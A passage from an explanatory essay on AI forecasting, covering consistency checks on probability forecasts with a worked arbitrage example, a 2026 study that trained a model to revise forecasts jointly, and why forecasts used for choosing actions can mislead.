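Bad luck explains why many forecasts from 2022 failed together, but it doesn't explain as well why new forecasts erred in the same direction years later, after forecasters had seen the earlier surprises. The list of failures may also be selective. Metaculus users, for example, rightly doubted that a winning bot would beat the Pros by mid-2025. Merrill and colleagues found the opposite error in forecasts of epidemics and prices, where models extrapolated fast growth too readily. A forecaster therefore can't fix both errors with a general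 rule to trust trends more or less.

Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications. A user could instead ask which policies would be best if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but that is a conditional question, and it is uncertain how well AI systems answer those.

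### Consistency checks

Some questions have no outcome, such as whether unemployment would have been lower if a central bank had cut interest rates a year earlier. Answers to such questions can still contradict one another. A consistency check looks for contradictions by testing whether a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a central bank will cut rates next month, a 50% chance that unemployment will fall if it does, and a 30% chance that both will happen. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of both (0.4 × 0.5), so at least one of the three is wrong. A gambler could take advantage of the mistake if the model had to bet at its own odds:

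- The gambler sells the model a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if both events happen.
- The gambler sells it another ticket for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if there is no cut.
- The gambler buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is a cut and unemployment falls, with a full refund if there is no cut.

The gambler starts with a profit of 10 cents and keeps it in every case. If there is a cut and unemployment falls, the gambler pays out $1 and receives $1. If there is a cut but unemployment doesn't fall, nobody pays anything. If there is no cut, the 50-cent payment and the 50-cent refund cancel out.

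In tests of language models, those that give more consistent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Scores on some consistency checks, including one on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score, but other checks were much less informative. Better models may be better at both, in which case making one model's answers more consistent wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

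*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another. A forecasting system usually answers each question separately, so it can give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%. The researchers had a language model take ForecastBench questions and write related ones about the opposite event, all the other possible outcomes, and broader or narrower versions of the event. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then forecast each question after searching for news. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

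A smaller model was trained to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. On 1,587 later questions, its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the different kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

Among the other methods, the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate. Adjusting the forecasts mathematically removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed every violation, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten repeated forecasts left about half of the inconsistency but improved the score by 6.6%.

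In the rate-cut example, the model can remove the contradiction by lowering its 30% forecast to 20% or by raising its 50% forecast to 75%. The laws of probability don't determine which correction is better. If the true chance of both events happening is 30%, the first correction makes the forecasts consistent but less accurate. A model that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance also passes the simplest consistency check, even though its forecasts contain no information about which events are likely.

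Yuan and colleagues could train their model to choose good corrections because the original questions had outcomes, which let them reward accuracy as well as consistency. A question about what would have happened under a different policy has no observable outcome, so training can't reward accuracy on it. The model might have learned a general skill of weighing conflicting arguments that carries over to such questions, but consistency checks could show only that its answers fit together.

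### Predicting events and choosing actions

People often want forecasts to help them decide what to do. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for users of its forecasting software, recommends one tool for asking what happens if the world turns out a certain way and another for choices the user controls. The second tool forecasts the outcome under each option and states its assumptions about the intervention. This distinction is right, but it doesn't show that the second kind of forecast is accurate, and after a real decision, we see only the result of the option chosen.

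Choosing an option also makes forecasting errors more harmful, because the option with the best forecast tends to be one the system was too optimistic about. If a system forecasts the success of ten equally good policies, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest forecast will be about eight points too high on average. This can happen even if the system is unbiased across all ten. Tournaments don't reveal this problem, because the organisers pick the questions without looking at the forecasts.

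A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a city learns that its reservoir has an 80% chance of running dry, it may ration water and prevent the shortage. The forecast then gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, although it was useful and may have been right when the system made it. Bots in tournaments rarely have this effect, because few people act on their forecasts.

Past data become less useful when people adapt to a decision. A government may forecast the revenue from closing a tax loophole by looking at what companies paid last year, but the companies' accountants will look for another loophole. Freeciv replays would leave out much of this adaptation, because the game's computer players follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The problem is particularly difficult for a negotiator who relies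 on a commercial forecasting system, since the other side can buy the same system and prepare for its advice.
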